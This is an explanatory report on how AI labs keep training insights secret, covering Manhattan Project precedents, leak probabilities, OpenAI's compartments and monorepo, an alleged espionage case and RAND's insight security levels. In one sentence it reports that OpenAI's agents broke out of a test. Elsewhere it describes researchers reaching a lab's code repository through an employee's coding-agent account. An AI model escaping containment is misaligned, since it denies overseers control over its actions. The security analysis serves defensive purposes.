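Groves's staff eventually monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, heavy water or several related subjects. Groves had worried that the request might do more harm than good by telling every editor in the country what the government considered sensitive. The office also advised him to allow some local news about Oak Ridge and the reactor site at Hanford, Washington, because complete silence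 about thousands of new workers and evicted landowners would have looked odd. Despite the request, late in 1943 several Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said the Oak Ridge works was making "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war".

The best-known scare began in March 1944, when the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a short story by Cleve Cartmill that described an atomic bomb in some detail. Military intelligence suspected a leak. Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008) quotes the writer Robert Silverberg's account, in which investigators became more suspicious when they learned that Cartmill lived in Manhattan Beach, California. The address was useless as evidence of a leak, since many people with no secrets lived there too.

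The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, persuaded them that Cartmill had used only material from public libraries, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cartmill, Cleve* says this was true. Campbell also argued that a magazine known for atomic stories would give the secret away if it suddenly stopped printing them. Flerov had drawn the same inference from the missing physics papers. The fan magazine Scientifictionist (1946) and an August 1945 *New Yorker* interview with Campbell both say the Army accepted Campbell's argument.

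There is only poor evidence for the story that Campbell went further and worked out that there was a secret project because so many subscribers had changed their addresses to Los Alamos. If true, it would be a perfect example of the mosaic effect. A search for an original source in the online discussion *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers* found none. The story is missing from the two main studies of the Cartmill affair, both of which used released government files, and a writer then working on a book about Campbell thought it apocryphal. Los Alamos staff also received their mail through a box number in Santa Fe. Articles from 1949 confirm that the magazine sold very well at Oak Ridge, but by then the purpose of Oak Ridge was public knowledge.

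Feynman's account of leaving Princeton is a more believable example, though it too depends on his memory. The project told its physicists not to buy train tickets at Princeton's small station, where a rush of passengers to Albuquerque, New Mexico, might attract attention. Feynman assumed everyone else would obey, so he bought his there. The man at the station had been watching crates of scientific equipment leave for Albuquerque for weeks, and he said "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" when Feynman bought his ticket.

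## How do AI labs limit what their own staff know?

A lab's employees can leak only what they know, so someone who has never heard of a training method can't mention it at a party, list it on a professional profile or take it to a new employer. Fences, censorship and wartime conditions helped the Manhattan Project limit what people knew. AI labs have to do this with staff who go home in the evening and can resign at any time.

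### The arithmetic of access

Suppose that everyone who knows an insight has a 0.5% chance of disclosing it in any one year, by accident or on purpose, and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. The figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The chance of at least one disclosure is one minus the chance that all *n* people keep quiet:

chance of a disclosure = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

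With 300 people the answer is 78%, and with 30 it is 14%. It also depends on how long the secret has to last:

| People who know | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 14% | 36% |
| 300 | 31% | 78% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 98% | almost certain | almost certain |

If Aschenbrenner was right that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a breakthrough, most of the risk in the lower rows comes from people who could do their jobs without knowing those details.

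This calculation is weak because it assumes that people disclose independently of one another. People at one company go through the same lay-offs and power struggles, and the same rivals try to hire them. Suppose that nobody talks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth the company is in turmoil and everyone's chance of disclosing rises to 5%. Each person's average chance is still 0.5% a year. But the chance of at least one disclosure now averages about 10% a year with 300 people and 8% with 30, so cutting the list by nine-tenths would reduce the lab's risk by only about a fifth, less than it would gain by avoiding the turmoil.

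The people who stay on a shortened list are also more likely than average to disclose a secret, because they know the most, give the conference talks and get the job offers. Suppose that 30 central researchers each have a 2% chance of disclosing it and the other 270 people each have a third of 1%. The chance that at least one of the 300 discloses it is still 78%, but removing the 270 now lowers it only to 45%. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union, would have been on any list of people who needed to understand it.

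The formula also treats disclosure as all or nothing. A real remark may reveal only one step of a six-step method, or reach someone who can't use it. Limiting access still helps, but probably less than the drop from 78% to 14% suggests.

### Tents at OpenAI

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was developing its projects in "tents" open only to people it had "read in". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays the account, which came from unnamed people close to the company. Each tent kept a project's code, data and discussions closed to other teams. One tent covered o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs, isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, and blocked its internal systems from the internet by default.

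The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person said. This was also bad for security, because if OpenAI could share one fact with a colleague only by letting them into a tent, they would learn everything else in it too. The same person said that OpenAI had gradually got better at telling people only what they needed to know.

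According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI tightened its security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. Tents protect methods that ChatGPT's answers to users don't reveal, but they can't prevent distillation, the kind of copying alleged here, because the copier needs only those answers.

### The shared code repository

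The tents apparently left a lot of OpenAI's work exposed. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had begun raising concerns about operational security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, November 2026). Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

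Their main example was OpenAI's "monorepo", a single repository that held most of its code. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its size, density and complexity may once have deterred spies, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a platform for storing code, and Slack, a messaging service.

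OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five people also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts may be true, since the five people were describing how much ordinary employees could see and OpenAI was describing what was kept from them. An outsider can't tell how much of the valuable material ordinary employees could see. Keeping a secret component in its own repository doesn't hide it completely if other code has to use it. An engineer who reads the other code can see the component's inputs and outputs, and may be able to guess roughly what it does.

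Broad access also makes each account more valuable to an intruder. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how researchers from the security start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's monorepo in less than 72 hours through an employee's account with Codex, the company's coding agent. They did not need any of OpenAI's staff to be disloyal or talkative. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the code.

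Reuters reported that in August 2026 the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. On 2 November OpenAI announced a security "sprint" with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, doubted that any leading lab would accept the delay that good security brings, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

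The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees told OpenAI executives that the company was not testing its models securely enough, months before its agents broke out of a test. The breakout was a failure to contain the models, and it shows little about which employees could read what information.

### The hidden recorder

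On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's announcement. OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and the company concluded that it had been there for about two days. Its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors allege that security cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there. They also allege that he later left a bag containing a similar recorder in another room.

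Officials say the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Prosecutors have since added that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations, and he is presumed innocent. A court released him on bond in November, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). By early December, prosecutors were asking a judge to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

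The alleged searches are the part of the case most relevant to compartmentalization. Prosecutors say that before the recorder appeared, the engineer repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. According to a court filing that Reuters cites, he also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

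None of these questions is about a training method, and an employee might have an innocent reason to ask any one of them. If the allegations are true, he used the mosaic effect as an employee, combining facts that the company had no reason to hide from its staff. The limits on who could attend the meetings would also have worked, since he wouldn't have needed a recorder if he had been allowed in.

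### What other labs disclose

Anthropic publishes more about how it guards its models than about which employees may learn its training methods. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, highlights two controls from the company's February 2026 risk report. One lets computers run only programs Anthropic has approved, and the other limits how much data can leave its network in a given time.

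The second control is much better at protecting weights than insights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a lab let 10 gigabytes of data out a day (an invented figure), a thief would need 100 days to copy the model. At the same rate, a ten-page description of how the lab trained it would take less than a second.

A lab's list of people with access also has to include outsiders, such as contractors. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, according to attacksurfaceai. The group could use the model, but wouldn't have learned from using it how Anthropic made it.

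Google DeepMind seems to have published even less about internal access. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 compared its security with a RAND level, but that level was for model weights. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra security during development for models that reach its Critical level, even if the company never releases them. attacksurfaceai complains that the details of these measures are vague or missing.

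Labs may have compartments that they don't describe publicly, because a published list would show rivals which projects a lab considers most valuable.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2026 framework is a way to compare such measures. To build it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sent worksheets to 20 experts. Ten of them attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for about 45 minutes each. Four of the 20 specialized in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human spying, but only one in AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how a secret might get out than how much a precaution would slow down a research team.

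The experts judged which attacks each class of adversary could carry out and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to calculate "gap scores", and used them to find where a draft level was too weak or stricter than necessary. The levels are therefore based on informed opinion, not trials at real labs.

The resulting catalogue contains 44 ways to acquire an insight, in nine categories:

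- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system
- attacking AI systems themselves
- human intelligence, such as bribery and elicitation
- gaining access to data or networks by less obvious means, including eavesdropping
- getting physical access to equipment
- attacking suppliers

Five of the six attack methods that RAND added to its earlier list for model weights involve watching, overhearing or talking to people. Such methods matter much more for insights than for weights, because nobody can memorise a file of weights. One of them is hiding recording equipment where staff discuss insights, as in the OpenAI allegations.

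RAND then defines five insight security levels (ISLs). Each includes everything in the levels below it, along with the matching protections for model weights:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the lab divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One person with some security experience, several days, up to $1,000 | It doesn't, but it secures accounts and computers |
| ISL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it |
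| ISL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Compartments have codenames and membership lists, which software enforces |
| ISL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Each compartment has its own encryption keys |
| ISL5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | The most sensitive compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

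RAND says a system at any of the first four levels will "likely" stop at least most attacks of the corresponding kind. For ISL5, it says only that a lab could "plausibly" claim to stop most attacks of the kind matched to that level.

RAND doesn't say which level any particular insight needs. A lab might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights if it thought an adversary was more likely to target the weights.

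Different parts of a lab can also be at different levels. attacksurfaceai puts the leading labs' overall security at roughly the third level of RAND's older scale for weights. A tent with a controlled list of members partly resembles ISL3. But a repository where any engineer can read about sensitive projects unrelated to their work, as Reuters's sources describe, would fail even ISL2's informal rule.

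Codenames at ISL3 are supposed to reveal nothing, and RAND recommends keeping the list that matches them to projects secret too. Labs give some of their teams much more descriptive names. For example, OpenAI advertised jobs on a "Synthetic RL" team, so anyone who read the adverts could tell roughly what the team did.

### How Dr. Chen gets her answer

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its Training Process team has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, doesn't need the recipe, but she does need to know how its efficiency changes with the mix of data.

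With no protection, an employee who wants another team's recipe asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes all of it, including the settings and the analysis behind it, into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company logs the message and secures the systems, but any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password, can still read everything in the other team's repository.

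The big change comes at ISL2, where Dr. Chen can no longer open the repository. She asks her manager, who asks the leader of the Training Process team. The leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the recipe. Managers have to ask what she needs, but this requires no new technology.

At the higher levels she gets much the same information, but the company controls the transfer more tightly. At ISL3 her team is called SUMMIT and the other team is ALPINE. A member of ALPINE writes a sanitised summary and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. Someone who tried to collect material from one compartment after another would set off a series of alerts.

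At ISL4, two people in ALPINE have to approve the request. The summary carries a hidden mark unique to Dr. Chen's copy, so the company can trace it if it turns up elsewhere. Her computer tracks any document she writes that draws on the summary and limits where she can send it. An intruder who took over every SUMMIT server still couldn't read ALPINE's files, because ALPINE uses different encryption keys.

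At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may know that ALPINE exists but don't know the technical answer. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary inside their own secure building, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry it on a storage device to a handover point, and the company wipes the device afterwards. A spy in one compartment would learn nothing directly about the other, so an adversary would have to run a separate operation against each.

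Most of the reduction in the number of people who know the recipe happens by ISL2. The later levels cost far more and mainly stop determined attackers from getting around the restriction, so ISL2 is good value for limiting access.

The example is a little too convenient, because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask. Nobody at FrontierOrg would request a summary of a result they didn't know existed, and Szilard blamed the Manhattan Project's compartmentalisation for missed connections of this kind. A sanitised summary can also be a secret itself. A rival who learned that the recipe works well only with one unusual kind of data would know where to look, much as German physicists would have if they had learned of the graphite measurement.

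The number of exchanges also grows faster than the number of compartments. Five compartments make ten pairs that might need to share something, while ten make 45. Doubling the number of compartments roughly doubles an attacker's work, but it could more than quadruple the channels the lab has to supervise.

### What the highest levels would cost

RAND thinks many labs may already have most of the first two levels in place. ISL3 would be a noticeable burden, because it would ban the use of personal devices for AI research and require regular spot checks and software that looks for unusual behaviour. RAND compares it to what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do.

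Under ISL4, employees would need permission for some foreign travel, would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They might have to open their bags when leaving a secure area. The lab would review their papers and social media posts, and make people in powerful roles take holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything wrong. Sensitive work would move to networks with no internet connection, in buildings shielded against radio signals and sound. Developers handling sensitive insights couldn't use another company's cloud-based coding assistant, though a frontier lab could presumably run its own.

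At ISL5, nobody could work on the protected insights from home or discuss them outside approved areas, and some staff might have to live on site. Only people with one country's security clearance, or an equivalent check, would have access. Foreign employees would generally be excluded, so an American lab could lose some of its best researchers. Staff in the most sensitive compartments would work in only one compartment at a time and might have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving to another. The lab would have to follow all these rules even during an emergency, such as a system failure.

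A lab couldn't adopt these measures quickly after a scare. RAND estimates that suitable buildings could take years to construct and approve, and thinks some measures might need government help. It advises labs that may one day want ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning now.

The experts agreed on compartmentalization, the danger from insiders and most of what belongs in the first two levels, but they disagreed about physical measures. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against a state. Each group may have been generalising from the attackers it had dealt with.

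The group also argued about measures that would hurt productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth those drawbacks in a particular company. RAND leaves that decision to each lab. The group included only one AI researcher, who couldn't have settled the question for the whole industry.

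OpenAI's experience with tents suggests that how much compartments hinder work depends partly on how well a lab designs them. The "everything or nothing" stage was both slow and leaky, so a lab with equally crude compartments could improve its security and its productivity together. Once a lab shares only what people need, it can no longer improve both at once. attacksurfaceai suggests that, before tightening the rules, labs ask staff what working conditions they could accept, which would at least make resignations less likely. The independence example gives another reason to ask, since a policy that makes everyone resentful at once could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

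### AI assistants that read everything

Internal AI tools create a path between compartments, a problem Groves didn't have. An assistant is most useful when it can search all of a company's code and documents, but it may then have wider access than any of its users. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant can reveal restricted work while completing someone's code or answering an innocent question, without the user intending to break any rule. Thousands of people could therefore come across a secret that 30 people know.

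George Koval's radiation checks gave him similarly wide access at Oak Ridge. An assistant widens access further because it can answer every employee's questions at the same time and combine facts from different teams. Employees can ask it for a pattern that they would otherwise have to read hundreds of documents to find.

The simplest precaution is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. If Dr. Chen can't open ALPINE's files, neither can the assistant when it is working for her. This can work when the assistant looks up documents to answer each question, but not if the lab has trained it on them, because what it learned is then spread through its weights, where file permissions don't apply. Removing the most sensitive pages before training may not be enough, because a model can infer what is missing, as Treutlein and colleagues' model did when it identified Paris.

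Telling an AI assistant to keep a secret isn't reliable. When Holtzman and West told models to keep a word secret, the stories they wrote still gave it away. RAND recommends reviewing any use of sensitive insights as training data and keeping the resulting models inside the same security boundary as the insights. Under a strict reading of that advice, a lab with ten compartments would need ten assistants, each without the others' information. The lab would then lose much of the benefit of having one assistant that could connect the compartments' work.

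A lab can record every question employees ask an assistant, which gives assistants one advantage over talkative colleagues. Prosecutors have described the OpenAI engineer's alleged searches, which suggests that somebody kept such a record. Software could check for employees who ask about many unrelated projects, much as FrontierOrg's software checks for unusual transfers. But researchers trying to connect ideas from different teams would ask similar questions, so the lab would have to investigate some of its most curious employees as well as any spies.

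## How can a lab control what it publishes and what its staff say?

Limits on internal access reduce the number of people who can give a secret away, but they don't affect the papers, adverts and profiles that anyone can read. In RAND's framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an attack as acquiring an insight without authorization. A rival who infers an insight from published papers and job adverts needs no authorization, so none of the framework's 44 attack methods covers this kind of inference. The closest methods are elicitation and model extraction, in which an attacker infers part of a model from its answers to many queries.

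The gap matters because RAND chose its defences to match the attacks on its list. Some of these defences still limit what a lab reveals publicly. At ISL1, staff sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that specifically cover insights. OPSEC training and formal procedures for departing staff begin at ISL2, and codenames at ISL3. But RAND doesn't call for a review of papers, blog posts and online profiles until ISL4, the level meant to stop a hundred specialists with $10 million, even though reading a paper costs almost nothing. A lab that followed the framework literally would ban personal laptops from AI research, an ISL3 measure, before it reviewed its researchers' papers. RAND says that its list isn't exhaustive, and the big labs started reviewing papers before reaching ISL4.

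### Reviewing a paper before release

A lab should begin its review before the researchers write the paper, because people who have spent months on a draft will fight harder for it.

The lab first has to choose who decides what can be made public. At least one reviewer must know the lab's most important secrets, or the lab may publish something without seeing why it matters, as two physicists did with a result on neptunium in 1940. Insiders often misjudge what outsiders could deduce, so a second reader who doesn't know the secret, or an AI model with web access, should try to work out what the draft implies.

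The most useful question for reviewers is what a competent rival would do differently after reading the paper. Ablations, failed experiments and footnotes that give the number of chips deserve particular attention. Reviewers also need a record of what the lab has already disclosed, including in regulatory forms. OpenAI's form on training data, for example, contained facts that its system card left out.

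The reviewers can then approve the paper, delay it, cut parts of it or reject it. Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a *Financial Times* report based on seven current and former research scientists and relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the same report, DeepMind replied that researchers learn early on from the rules what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

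An embargo stops rivals from using a result while it is new. If the delay is always six months, readers can assume that the lab had each result at least six months before publishing it. They may also conclude that the lab has since moved on to something better. Varying the delay would make the dates harder to guess. The policy change also drew attention. A day after the report, The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quoted a start-up's chief executive on "the end of an era of openness".

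Cutting a passage has a similar drawback, because a visible gap shows readers roughly where the sensitive material is. A vaguer sentence hides the gap, but then people who rely on a safety report can't tell that anything is missing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company will publish its risk reports with some redactions, to protect details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents it requires, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. A lab also needs to make the same cuts in every version of a document, or readers can combine the versions to fill the gaps, as Wellerstein did with the secrecy guide.

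Researchers need a way to appeal when the lab refuses to publish their papers, preferably to someone senior who doesn't run the product the paper affects. The accounts of DeepMind's rules mention extra approvals but no appeal. A lab could also record the date of a withheld result, as Breit's committee did for physicists in 1940, so that the researchers eventually get credit for being first.

### When review protects the company's image

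A publication review meant to protect secrets can easily start holding back work that is merely embarrassing. Former DeepMind researchers said that the lab had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Selective publication can backfire even as a way of hiding poor results. Suppose a lab publishes 90% of the comparisons that its model wins and 30% of those that it loses. An expected comparison is then seven times as likely to be missing after a loss (70%) as after a win (10%). If it doesn't appear, an outsider who had thought a win and a loss equally likely should put the chance of a loss at about 88%.

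OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* notes that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, considered the company's research review too harsh. It also cites a *WIRED* report that the head of the team studying AI's effect on work answers to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job includes defending the company's reputation. Neither point proves that anyone suppressed a finding. But if researchers suspect that reviewers are protecting the company's image, they may stop taking reviewers seriously when they block a paper for genuine security reasons.

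Anthropic has said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and sends difficult cases to formal review. It has declined to explain in detail what it considers safe, which is sensible, since rivals would learn from detailed criteria where to look.

Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that in 2025 Meta added another review for papers from FAIR, its fundamental research lab. Some members saw this as a loss of freedom. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, told colleagues that perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist. Outsiders would notice such a resignation far more readily than an unpublished paper.

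### Adverts, posts and conferences

A lab can make its job adverts disclose less by asking for a general skill and leaving out the project. "Engineer for low-power devices" reveals less than "camera engineer for a portable device". The lab can explain the job at the interview, after the candidate has signed an NDA. A vaguer advert stops casual readers from inferring a product from a list of skills, but it attracts more unsuitable applicants. It also moves some of the risk to the interview, because rejected candidates will remember the questions.

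A vague job advert stands out if all the others are specific, and so does a codename like "Project Heron" listed between "Payments" and "Customer Support". A lab would do better to write all its technical adverts in the same style and give all its research teams neutral names, including teams whose work isn't secret.

A lab can't review every post by every employee, so it has to rely mostly on guidance. Staff need to know which subjects to avoid, but a precise list of them would be a summary of the lab's secrets. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the same worry when censors asked American editors not to mention uranium. The list should therefore be broad enough to include many harmless subjects, and should cover failed experiments as well as successes.

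Checking the slides for a talk is easier than controlling what the speaker says in response to questions. The speaker needs a standard reply, such as "I don't discuss unpublished experiments", but it works only if they also use it when the truthful answer would be boring. If they describe nine failed ideas and decline to discuss the tenth, listeners can infer that the tenth is the one being protected.

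ISL4's travel approvals and ISL5's limits on attending events where someone might try to recruit staff reduce opportunities for elicitation. They also keep staff away from conferences they used to attend, and an observer could draw conclusions from those absences, as Flerov did from the missing fission papers. A less drastic measure is to let researchers attend, tell them beforehand which subjects to avoid, and ask them afterwards who was unusually curious and about what. Their answers would also help the lab with the second OPSEC step, finding out what its rivals want to know.

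### When people leave

At ISL2, a departing employee loses access to the lab's systems, returns any devices, confirms that no company data remains in personal accounts, and is reminded of the promises in the NDA. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk), a law firm's advice to AI companies, also recommends a sworn certificate. It suggests closer monitoring of valuable staff who are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign.

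Exit interviews are more useful against careless disclosure than against theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not recognise that something they know is a proprietary insight. The interviewer can explain that failed approaches and rough performance figures count too. Describing general categories is safer than listing the most sensitive things the employee knows, because a list would give a valuable summary to someone who may soon join a competitor. Extra monitoring also carries a risk, because colleagues may notice that someone has suddenly lost access and guess that they are leaving.

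International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that some DeepMind staff in London have contracts barring them from criticising Google even after they leave. Google said that it doesn't enforce this against former employees and has changed the terms for new ones, but workers want the clause removed from existing contracts too. Such a clause is a poor way to protect insights, because it doesn't stop a former employee from describing a secret training method in detail, as long as they criticise no one, and it could block a safety warning that reveals no method.

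A paid non-compete period is more targeted. The employer pays a departing employee to stay away from competitors for some months, as trading firms commonly do, so that the employee's knowledge is out of date by the time a rival can use it. This is one of the few measures that address what people remember, including what failed. But it also reveals information, because outsiders can infer from a long gap on a professional profile which people, and so which specialities, the lab considered worth paying to keep idle.

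The leading American labs most need non-competes but mostly can't use them, because they recruit mainly in San Francisco. California law voids nearly all contracts that stop someone from working in a lawful occupation, and since 2024 this has applied even if the employee signed in another state. A lab there can reward people for staying, for example with shares that they receive gradually, but it can't enforce a promise not to join a competitor, even if it paid for that promise. English courts have traditionally been willing to enforce a non-compete that is no wider than the employer reasonably needs, so a San Francisco lab may be able to use one for its London staff.

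### Traceable copies

RAND also recommends, at ISL4, making each person's copy of a sensitive document traceable. Each copy might carry a hidden mark, like the one on Dr. Chen's summary, or a small change to the content, such as a different training setting. RAND calls the second method a canary trap.

A lab needs only a few differences between versions to tell recipients apart. If each difference can take one of two forms, *k* differences distinguish 2ᵏ people, so five are enough for 30 people and nine for 300. A leaker who paraphrases will lose some of them. If only three of the five remain in the leaked text, the lab can still narrow 32 possible versions to four.

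Giving each employee a slightly different copy of a document may deter deliberate leaks and helps to trace those that happen, but it does nothing to prevent inference from public facts. Two employees who compare their copies will notice the differences, and if those include false technical settings, a colleague might waste an expensive experiment on one. Varying only harmless wording avoids the second problem. If the lab publicly disciplines someone after a leaked recipe appears online, it confirms that the recipe was real.

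### One insight, trace by trace

The five OPSEC steps are easier to judge when applied to a particular secret. Suppose a lab called Larkfield has found a way to train one large model across several distant data centres. Normally the chips have to exchange updates constantly over very fast links, so labs want them in one place. Larkfield's method lets the chips exchange updates far less often.

**Critical information.** Larkfield wants to hide that the method works at full scale and which of its ingredients makes it work. The lab can't hide its interest in the subject, which many labs share.

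**Threats.** A rival with several medium-sized sites would gain most. It can read anything public, and independent analysts may do the combining for it.

**Vulnerabilities.** Larkfield follows the project from hiring to publication and finds six traces. For each, it guesses a likelihood ratio for the claim that the method works at full scale.

**Risks and countermeasures.** It then chooses whether to remove, delay, blur or accept each one:

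| Trace | Ratio before | Choice | Ratio after | Cost or new signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with an ablation of the method | 20 | Delay | 1 | The authors may lose credit for being first |
| Advert asking for experience of training across distant sites | 4 | Blur to "distributed systems" | 1.5 | More unsuitable applicants |
| "Cross-Site Training" team on staff profiles | 3 | Remove the name | 1.2 | Old copies of profiles survive |
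| Conference talk about slow links | 2 | Blur, by discussing only published work | 1 | A duller talk |
| Network lease in a supplier's accounts | 2 | Accept | 2 | None |
| Permits for three medium-sized sites | 1.5 | Accept | 1.5 | None |

An analyst who starts at 10% and finds all six traces multiplies the odds by 1,440 and ends above 99%. After the changes, the multiplier is 5.4 and the analyst ends at about 38%. Larkfield hasn't hidden the project, but a rival that redirected its research on this evidence would now be taking a serious risk.

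If the lab only delayed the paper, the other five traces would still leave the analyst at 89%. If it fixed those five but not the paper, the analyst would be at 92%. Publication review and control of job adverts therefore protect the secret much better together than either does alone, even though different departments usually run them. The paper also deserves special care because it is the only trace that reveals which ingredient matters.

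The ratios are guesses, and the traces aren't fully independent, since Larkfield advertised partly because it had formed the team. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Larkfield accepts the permits because it can't avoid them, and because many labs spread out their sites just to find enough electricity. It accepts the lease because breaking the contract would cost more than the clue is worth.

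Cancelling the talk would have removed that trace, but the conference had already announced the talk, so a cancellation might have given outsiders better evidence than the talk itself.

Larkfield should then check the result. It could ask an AI agent to predict, from public material, the main research projects of Larkfield and several competitors. If the agent suggests cross-site training for every lab, a correct answer about Larkfield is a lucky guess, the kind that Al Ameen's formula separates from real leakage. The lab would need to repeat the check as new traces appear, and drop the precautions once a rival publishes something similar.

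### Decoys and misleading statements

The government's OPSEC method includes misleading the adversary as a countermeasure, and officials at Oak Ridge told workers a false story about what their plant made. A lab might similarly advertise jobs on a project that doesn't exist or hint that it has abandoned a method that works.

A company with investors has much less freedom to do this than an army. American securities law forbids false statements and misleading half-truths about facts that matter to people buying or selling a company's shares. It generally allows silence unless a specific rule requires disclosure, so saying "we don't comment on our research plans" is much safer than falsely saying "we have stopped work on this". The ban on fraud also covers private companies that sell shares. Anthropic, listed since November, now has many more shareholders who could sue.

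Laws also limit the decoys a lab can plant. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can be fined for giving the authorities false or misleading information, and California's 2025 law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Not every decoy would break these rules. A fake advert for a minor job might not matter to investors or to safety, though it would still waste applicants' time. The public may also trust a lab's safety reports less if it discovers that the lab plants false information elsewhere.

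A lab can get some of the same benefit honestly by being equally open about its unimportant work. If it regularly publishes minor papers and describes routine jobs, analysts have more leads to follow and gaps are harder to notice. The canary traps that RAND recommends also use false statements, but these stay inside the company unless someone leaks them.

### What the law protects

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and if the information is valuable partly because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. NDAs, access limits and exit procedures therefore also give a lab evidence to show a court. A lab that let its engineers describe a method at conferences would struggle to claim later that the method was secret.

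The act expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means", so a lab normally has no claim against someone who works out a method from papers, prices and adverts. If the method is easy enough to work out from public clues, the lab may even lose its protection against people who take it by other means.

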